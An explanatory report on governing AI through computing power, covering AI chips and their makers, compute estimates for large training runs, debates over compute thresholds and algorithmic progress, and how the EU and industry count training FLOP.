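# Governing AI through computing power: accounting, verification and the chips-for-peace proposal

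## Computing power, AI chips and the companies that make them

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Governments already invest in domestic chip production, subsidise computing for users outside the big technology companies, and limit hardware sales to competing countries, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Under more ambitious proposals, states would check one another's use of chips, or countries that accept safety commitments would be offered chips. How far any of these measures could work depends on what the hardware does, who makes it and how much exists.

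### What an AI chip does

The models behind chatbots and coding assistants are neural networks. Each contains billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses in a huge number of simple multiplications and additions to produce the model's output. Most of these calculations do not depend on one another's results, so a processor that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that does them one at a time.

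An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for this kind of parallel arithmetic. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell families, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. Most public figures on AI hardware come from Epoch AI's databases. Nvidia's chips descend from graphics processors, which is why people still call them GPUs. The H100, a Hopper chip that Nvidia released in 2022 at about $34,000, has become the field's standard point of comparison.

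One chip provides far too little computing power, or "compute", to train a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Developers join tens or hundreds of thousands of chips into a cluster, which Sastry and colleagues define as any amount of compute that works as a single system. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results and sit idle while they wait for data, so developers usually keep a cluster inside one large data centre. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are within roughly 10 km of each other.

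### Training and inference

Pre-training comes first and uses the most hardware in one place. The model predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text and other data, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The compute required rises with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of times the developer reuses that data. A large run occupies its cluster for weeks or months.

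Developers then train the model further in a stage called post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, which separate groups of chips can do without constant communication between them. Fine-tuning trains a model on a smaller, specialised set of examples and usually uses a small fraction of the compute that pre-training did.

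Inference is running the finished model to get answers. A single reply uses very little compute, but a popular service runs many copies of its model around the clock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference for its users, who number about a billion. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than big training runs.

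The balance between these stages can shift from one model to the next. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it was focusing on post-training, which would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments on a model as large as GPT-4.5.

### The units

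A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures the total computation in a training run, and FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster computes.

A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Halving the bit length of the numbers roughly doubles the operations the chip can do each second, and AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or even 4-bit ones. A figure in FLOP/s therefore means little without the bit length. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's specification as 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers.

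US export controls deal with the problem by multiplying the two quantities. Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length. For the H100:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800.

With 16-bit numbers the chip does about half as many operations, each on numbers twice as long, and the TPP comes out the same.

Researchers prefer to count hardware in bulk in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 counts for about two-thirds of an H100, and Nvidia's older A100 for about a third.

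All these figures describe chips' theoretical peak speed, and real workloads reach only part of it. For inference, memory and the links between chips can matter as much as arithmetic. Epoch AI introduced a separate index for inference in November 2026 for this reason. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents can therefore miss much of the capacity that new hardware adds.

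Electricity use is a cruder measure, but outsiders can sometimes observe it. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 megawatts (MW), excluding servers, networking and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's rule that a site draws about twice as much power as its chips would give 14 MW, but 10 MW is accurate enough for order-of-magnitude estimates.

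Power draw per H100-equivalent also varies with the chip. The computing equipment at Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre of SpaceXAI (the company behind the Grok models), draws 1,246 MW and supplies 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 845 watts each. At New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic and filled with Trainium2 chips, the figure is nearly 1,270 watts.

### Who makes the chips

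Production starts with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which weigh 165 tons each and print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells them.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips, whoever designed them. It makes them on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon, typically 300 mm across, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing heavily in Arizona and also in Japan and Germany.

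TSMC also does the advanced packaging. A finished AI chip contains several pieces of silicon, and TSMC's process for mounting them side by side on one base is called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks packaging separately from fabrication because either can run short while the other has spare capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten know of no alternative to CoWoS at a comparable scale.

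The other pieces in the package are stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it working. They are the most expensive component of the chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of this memory and ship it to TSMC for assembly. In late 2025, its supply was perhaps the tightest limit on global AI chip production.

Most AI chip designers own no factories. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips and send the files to TSMC for manufacture. Google's partner Broadcom handles the physical design of the TPU and places the orders. The table gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100 equivalents, taken from Voronoi's graphic *Ranked*. Few of these companies publish chip sales, so the last column lists the evidence that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses to estimate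 each designer's volumes.

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 | Share | Basis of Epoch AI's sales estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | Reported revenue and average prices, checked against Nvidia's own disclosures |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% | Broadcom's statements about revenue, and a model of production cost |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% | Partial revenue disclosures and analysts' price estimates |
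| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% | Size of known data centres, plus analysts' estimates |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% | Outside analysts' volume estimates |

The Amazon figures are the weakest. You et al. start from two campuses that together hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. They judge that this is around half of all the Trainium2 chips in use, which gives a total of two to three million.

US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes other designers' AI chips, so its Ascend chips now come through a separate manufacturing chain. Huawei still relied on imported TSMC silicon and imported memory until the controls tightened. It accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025 but a smaller share of computing power, because each Ascend is slower than its American rivals. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus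 2.

The companies that buy chips in bulk are at the end of the chain. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, largely in its own TPUs. Several of these companies rent capacity to others through cloud services, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

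A frontier model typically depends on one lithography supplier, one chip fabricator, three memory makers and one or two cloud providers. Advocates of compute governance see these few companies as places where a government could apply a rule.

### How many chips there are

By the end of 2025, the five designers in the table had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the computing power sold by then was about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were operating. The chip count and the computing power total happen to match because older chips worth a fraction of an H100 offset newer ones worth two or more. The two totals are easy to confuse, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite 20.2 million "chips", which looks like the total in H100-equivalents.

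Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips have a 90% range whose top is about twice its bottom. The estimates cover chips delivered, some of which sit unused for months until a building or a power connection is ready. They leave out smaller chip designers and don't subtract chips that owners have retired, though retirements matter little while most of the stock is under two years old.

Epoch AI has published no full count for 2026, but past growth provides a basis for a rough guess. Chip designers' quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held, the first three quarters of 2026 would have added some 22 million H100-equivalents, more than all earlier sales combined. The one large figure available for the third quarter is consistent with this. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s, which is roughly double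 Google's number for the end of 2025.

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. Location is a poor guide to who uses this compute, however. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found a similar American share among large clusters, points out that customers elsewhere can use many of these machines through the cloud.

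Epoch AI's median estimates of the computing power used by five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier lab and SpaceXAI) at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the total sold. OpenAI's estimate is the highest, at 1.7 million, but its range overlaps with Google DeepMind's.

### The largest training runs of 2026

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's overview is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That entry is probably out of date, since the overview still lists New Carlisle as the biggest data centre, although Colossus 2 has passed it.

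The available figures for 2026 are outsiders' estimates. A calculation posted under *My picture of the present in AI* on the forum LessWrong puts training compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP each for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. It is based on an assumed 300 MW for the training run, enough to power about 200,000 H100s. Their combined peak is 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. Running them for three months at 40% of that peak gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take a single H100 about 52,000 years.

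Every input to that estimate is an assumption. Two months at 30% utilization would halve the result, and four months at 50% would raise it to about 2.2 × 10²⁷. If the developer had used 16-bit numbers, the same chips would have done about half as many operations. Another LessWrong piece, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives the same figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ and attributes it "probably" to Mythos 5 and possibly to GPT-5.5, so which model the figure describes is also a guess. Epoch AI grades its own estimates as high-precision, low-precision or speculative, depending on how much a developer has disclosed, and these would be speculative. Based on these estimates, the largest runs of 2026 were probably around 10²⁷ FLOP, but the estimates are too imprecise to show which company's run was bigger.

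A run of that size would have taken up about 1% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. Colossus 2, as it stood in late November 2026, would finish such a run in about thirteen days if it could keep all its chips at the same 40% utilization.

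## The argument for governing AI through computing power

Sastry and colleagues argue for compute governance on the grounds that the amount of compute behind a model is among the most reliable signs of how much effect it could have, and that governments could monitor and restrict compute. The nineteen co-authors disagree about which of the policies they describe would be desirable, and they expect compute rules to work alongside other kinds of AI regulation.

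### Why compute, and why before deployment

Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable AI systems grew about 350-million-fold, doubling roughly every six months. Chips' performance per dollar doubled only every two years or so, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. They kept buying because the models kept getting better. Researchers describe this pattern with "scaling laws", in which a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as its size, training data and compute increase.

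Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate how people use finished AI models, as they do with most products, but doubt that regulating use alone would be enough for the most severe risks. A single copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so once someone has published or stolen the weights, a regulator has little hope of finding every copy. One copy could also be enough to cause severe harm, because someone who used it to design a pathogen could send the design anywhere. Training a frontier model is much harder to hide, and it happens before anyone can use the model.

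### The four properties

The second step, that governments could control compute, depends on four properties. Compute is detectable, because a large cluster fills a large building and draws as much power as a town. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two people can't use the same processing time. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, very few companies make the chips. The table compares compute with the other inputs to a model and with the model itself, using the authors' ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements.

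| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Data, algorithms and trained models are information, and copying information costs almost nothing. Their owners can keep them secret, but nobody can withdraw them after publication. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Few organisations can produce a frontier model, which helps governance, but the finished model is a file that a thief could steal. Researchers' skills are harder to copy, but they are also hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can control people.

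The high ratings for compute apply much more to the hardware than to what people do with it. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its computers are training a model, serving customers or doing something unrelated to AI. Some sites may also be underground or inside other industrial buildings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises policies that cite these properties for assuming, without demonstrating, that the necessary technical controls are feasible.

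### Three uses

Sastry and colleagues group the possible policies by what they would give a government: visibility, allocation or enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI and how. The simplest example is requiring cloud providers and AI developers to report training runs above a certain size. A regulator that knows about a run can ask for safety tests before the model is released, and it knows whom to contact after an accident.

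Allocation means influencing who gets compute and how quickly. A familiar example is subsidised computing for universities. A more radical one is a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market prices, then resell or lease them in stages. In the paper's example, the reserve reviews the state of AI safety every six months and might release only half of the chips that customers have ordered. Such a reserve would push up chip prices, and its stock would lose value as newer chips came out.

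Enforcement means stopping or punishing violations. The paper suggests, among other things, chips that start a very large job only when several parties have signed it cryptographically. Nuclear weapons have a comparable safeguard, called a permissive action link, that requires more than one authorised person to unlock them. The paper calls this kind of enforcement highly speculative and notes that anyone with a veto over training runs would hold enormous power.

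A reporting duty needs a law and some paperwork, a compute reserve needs a lot of public money and political agreement, and the signed start-up needs technology that nobody has shown to be secure. Evidence for the four properties therefore supports these proposals to very different degrees.

### How closely capability follows compute

The best recent evidence on the first step of the argument is in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which separates the effect of training compute from that of better methods. Training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period the paper covers, while technical improvements shared by all developers made training about 7.5 times as efficient. The paper concludes that more compute explains most of the progress at the frontier, and that a developer is unlikely to stay in the lead without access to rapidly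 growing amounts of it.

In the same analysis, developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need to reach a given capability, and even models from a single developer vary widely. Two models trained with the same compute may therefore differ greatly in capability.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, collected cases in which a small model beats a much larger one. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama-3 easily outperforms Falcon, which has 180 billion weights. Aya 23, also with 8 billion, outperforms BLOOM, which has more than 20 times as many. Better data and training methods account for much of this. But these comparisons weaken the case for compute thresholds less than they seem to, because a developer can spend a lot of compute on a small model by training it on more data.

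The scaling laws are also of limited use to a regulator because they predict the error in guessing the next word, not particular skills. A skill such as writing working exploits for software may improve suddenly or not at all as that error falls. Some researchers think the sudden jumps partly reflect tests that give no credit for nearly right answers. Others reply that a nearly right answer often has no practical value. Either way, compute is a good guide to which few developers are likely to have the most capable models, but it doesn't reliably show what a given model can do.

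### Algorithmic progress

The link also changes over time. Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods and data that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years a capability that once took *C* takes *C* / *rᵗ*. For a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, at a threefold fall per year:

10²⁶ / 3⁴ = 10²⁶ / 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after four years.

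In hardware, assuming 8-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed, that is the difference between running about 48,000 H100s for a month and running about 600. A government could reasonably hope to know about every cluster of 48,000. Knowing about every cluster of 600 would be much harder, and many companies can afford that many chips.

The threefold figure is an older estimate from Ho and colleagues (2024). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises their finding that, across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall per year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

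Newer estimates are mostly higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate, also by Ho and colleagues, of about sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and gets a median of about tenfold, but the results range from twofold to 400-fold and its authors consider the method quite unreliable. The highest figure is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach each level of a capability index. The mean across levels, using weights the author chose subjectively, is about 60-fold, and the median is 16-fold.

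Small differences in the yearly rate make very large differences after four years:

| Yearly fall | Source | FLOP for a 10²⁶ capability after four years | Hardware for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, rounded | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 600 H100s for a month |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate, in *From AGI to ASI* | 7.7 × 10²² | 37 H100s for a month |
| 10-fold | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10²² | 5 H100s for a month |
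| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1 H100 for three weeks |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted mean | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1 H100 for under three hours |

The last row is hard to believe, which shows the danger of extrapolating a short burst of progress over four years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the compute needed falls each year by "several times", and possibly by ten times or more. Sixfold seems a sensible middle figure for now, but it is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

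A single rate may also not apply to both large and small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates the sources of the historical gains. Ho and colleagues' 2024 work implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small language models with and without the main innovations of those years and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements described in the literature added a further factor of less than ten.

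Most of the rest seems to come from methods whose savings grow with the amount of compute a developer has. The main one was the change from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolate to a 77-fold gap at the scale of 2017's large models. This change and a better balance between model size and data together account for 88% of the gains they can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

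These experiments used models with fewer than 30 million weights, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. The experiments also don't cover the recent advances in reinforcement learning. If the finding holds, someone with a small cluster gains less from new methods than the headline rates imply, and the lower rows of the table underestimate how long it will take before a small group could train such a model from scratch.

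### An expensive frontier and cheap old capabilities

People can also get a capability without training a model. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered 75% of the questions in a PhD-level science test correctly at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

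This is a price for inference, which cheaper hardware and competition between sellers also push down, so 13 should not be used in the formula for training compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a smaller fall in price, between fivefold and tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold of it to better algorithms. For governance, this means that a limit on how much inference someone can afford soon stops mattering for any capability already on the market.

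*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the main reply from supporters of compute governance. It treats a model's performance as a function of how much its developer spends on compute. As chips get cheaper and algorithms get better over time, a given level of performance costs less (the "access effect") and a given budget buys better performance (the "performance effect"). A university can now train a model that only a large company could have trained a few years ago, while the large company uses the same improvements to train a better one.

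The biggest spenders therefore reach each new capability first, followed by medium-sized companies and then individuals. In practice, the leaders' position is even stronger, because they also raise their budgets faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret. Suppose that frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave in November 2026, while the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year. In two years, a frontier run will be 25 times as large as it is now, and a capability that takes a full frontier run today will take 1/225 of one.

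That is a good answer to the claim that efficiency makes compute irrelevant, but Pilz and colleagues concede a lot in making it. They accept that dangerous capabilities spread, and claim only that oversight of large developers helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". During that time, governments and companies are supposed to build defences, for example by using the best models to find and fix software flaws before people can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work everywhere, because a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a slightly worse one.

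How much time there would be depends on how the capability spreads. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Their developers trained them on much larger machines and then published the weights, so users didn't need a cluster. Compute rules could still apply to those developers before they publish the weights, but couldn't control the copies afterwards.

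*The Closing Window* (2026) describes the worst outcome for compute governance. As algorithms improve, regulators have to keep lowering the compute threshold at which their rules apply. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, the approach would probably become infeasible. The paper cites estimates of yearly algorithmic progress from threefold to 60-fold, a range far too wide to predict when that might happen.

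### Compute as a proxy for risk

Hooker mainly criticizes the use of compute to decide which models are risky. Laws in several places have done this by setting a fixed number of FLOP above which a developer has extra duties. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, that nobody has justified the particular numbers, and that researchers have a bad record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Training compute also leaves out what happens after training, when a developer can make a model considerably more capable by letting it do more computation for each answer.

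Hooker's essay is out of date on one point. It said in 2024 that no deployed model reached the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and took this as a sign that the policy was about imagined future risks, but Grok 4 passed that figure in 2025. The rest of the essay has held up better, and some of the best examples come from proponents of compute rules. Sastry and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. They also cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Compute rules would miss both a harmful specialised model of AlphaFold 2's size and that kind of tampering.

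Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), reply that compute should serve as an initial filter. It identifies the few general-purpose models that deserve a closer look, and capability tests then determine how strictly to regulate them. They consider it misguided to ask whether capability thresholds are better, because regulators need both. A regulator can estimate a model's compute before training starts, when there is nothing yet to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the frontier language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute, so a new danger will probably appear in those models first.

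This defence is convincing when the threshold is used to choose which models to examine. It doesn't justify treating models below the threshold as safe, which any agency with a small staff will be tempted to do. Hooker recommends adjusting the threshold each year to the distribution of new models, and using an index that combines several measures instead of compute alone. Heim and Koessler are open to combining compute with other measures, such as capability tests or the number of users, so they and Hooker disagree less in practice than their titles suggest.

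*The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes a different criticism. It argues that governments favour compute because it suits the export controls they already know how to run on physical goods, and that this turns a disputed question about which uses of AI are dangerous into a question about what officials can count. This is a fair description of compute's appeal. Ease of counting is one of the four properties, and compute would be just as easy to count if it had little to do with risk.

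### Privacy, concentrated power and small developers

Sastry and colleagues raise the most serious political objections to their own proposal. People use computing for almost everything, so a government that monitors it could learn about their health, opinions or friends. Monitoring could also expose companies' trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues would therefore leave ordinary computing alone. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022 and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Checks on cloud customers could apply only to direct buyers of very large amounts of computing, and could use records that providers already keep for billing, such as chip-hours.

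This reply is strong for individuals but weaker for companies, because a regulator that collects details of every frontier training run becomes a valuable target for spies. The paper recommends collecting as little information as possible and guarding it well. It also expresses hope for technology that would let a regulator check whether a computation followed the rules without learning anything else about it.

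The objection about power is harder to answer. An authority that can grant or refuse large amounts of compute could favour friendly companies, suppress dissent or make bad economic decisions, and someone who would misuse a mechanism for switching chips off remotely could gain control of it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the properties that make compute governable, such as being easy to meter and deny, also let states and corporations control and monopolise it.

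The proponents offer legal and procedural safeguards, regular reviews of which hardware the rules cover, and a promise to restrict compute in advance only where the risk justifies it. These are sensible, but they depend on the good behaviour of the institutions that the critics distrust. Sastry and colleagues wrote that control over computation was "fairly widely distributed" in 2024, but five companies now own most of the world's AI compute, so a government that stayed out would leave the power with them. That weakens the critics' objection somewhat, although a regulator that works closely with the same five companies might only entrench them.

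Small developers fear the cost of compliance. Supporters replied in 2024 that the rules would never affect these developers, since 10²⁶ operations cost at least $100 million to rent and no start-up or university laboratory used that much computing power. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, which would lower the price to about $35 million after four years. Companies are also spending more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will have passed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and 165 will have passed 10²⁵.

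Raising the threshold as the frontier advances would spare smaller developers, but it would also exempt models with capabilities that seemed to need oversight a few years earlier. Lowering it as algorithms improve would keep those capabilities under the rules, but it would also extend the rules to universities, start-ups and eventually hobbyists. Exempting these groups is the best answer to the objections about privacy and cost. Sastry and colleagues would keep the exemption by limiting the rules to large-scale AI hardware, even as smaller machines become more capable. They would use the most powerful systems to build defences against misuse of less powerful ones.

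## Measuring the compute behind a model, and the thresholds in law

A law that applies above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP requires someone to work out how many operations a training run took. Developers estimate this total from the model's design or from how long their chips ran, and they have to decide which parts of the development process to count.

### Counting operations

The first method starts from the model. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (another name for a weight) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. That makes 6N operations per token, and for D tokens of training data:

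C ≈ 6ND

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

D, the number of training tokens, includes repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a developer that trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as 10 trillion tokens.

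The formula needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models. These contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its model database, therefore counts only the active experts. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Using all 671 billion would wrongly put the model far above the threshold, at 6 × 10²⁵.

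6ND also leaves out the computation needed to compare the tokens in a text with one another, which grows with the length of the text. The Commission accepts this omission if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, a condition every large language model easily meets. The 2020 scaling-law paper that the Commission cites uses the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) instead of the number of parameters, and the width is far smaller. At Llama 3.1 405B's width of 16,384, the omitted computation would roughly equal the counted computation for inputs of about 200,000 tokens. 6ND works for ordinary pre-training on short texts but could badly underestimate the compute used to train on very long ones.

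### Counting chip time

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve on the training calculations. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B gives 30.84 million H100-hours. Meta trained mainly with 16-bit numbers, at which an H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilization:

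(30.84 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is about 16% more than the first method gave. Some of the difference probably comes from hours that the chips lost to crashes and restarts, or spent on later stages of training. The rest depends on the utilization figure. Epoch AI puts the usual range for large runs at 30–50%, which gives estimates from 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵. The two methods agree at about 35%. The bit length matters even more, because using the H100's 8-bit speed by mistake would double the estimate.

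One of the Commission's examples shows how much the methods' estimates can differ. The Commission estimates that a language model with 1 billion parameters took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, based on 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilization of 50%. The 6ND formula gives the same total only if the model was trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. More likely, the chips ran far below half their peak speed or spent much of the time on something else.

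Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information. For many leading models it knows neither the parameter count nor the chip-hours, so it may infer compute by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Its 90% interval spans a factor of three in either direction for its most confident estimates and a factor of about 31 for speculative ones. A model with a speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore fall below even the EU's threshold.

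### What belongs in the total

Developers know their own chip-hours and parameter counts, so their main difficulty is deciding what to include in the count. The Commission's guidelines are the most detailed official guidance on this. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The main industry counterpart is the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. Both documents count every operation equally, whatever the bit length.

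| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | No specific rule |
| Private synthetic data | Included, with discarded samples | No specific rule |
| Public synthetic data | Excluded | No specific rule |
| Training of a "teacher" model for distillation | Excluded | No specific rule |
| Training of separate reward models | Excluded | No specific rule |
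| Failed experiments and abandoned versions | Excluded | Excluded |
| Merged models | Training of all the parts included | Training of all the parts included if the developer then trains them together |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Excluded | Excluded |
| Permitted inaccuracy | 30% | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% |

For the 10²⁵ threshold, the Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It excludes compute that helped only through what researchers learned from it, such as an experiment that led to a more efficient training method. It also excludes safety tests, which is sensible because a developer shouldn't come closer to a threshold by testing more.

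Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. In distillation, a related technique, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Here the Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data but not the compute used to train the teacher.

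These choices can decide whether a model is above the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a student with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A private teacher with 400 billion parameters generated 3 trillion tokens for the project, and the developer kept a tenth of them. Generating text needs only forward passes, so this took:

2 × (400 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

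The student's total under the Commission's rule is 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold. If the developer counted only the samples it kept, the total would be 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. Training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the student's total, but none of that counts towards the student.

Excluding the teacher model's computing makes practical sense because one teacher may serve dozens of students and its developer may already have duties for it. But a student's total can then greatly understate the computing that made it capable.

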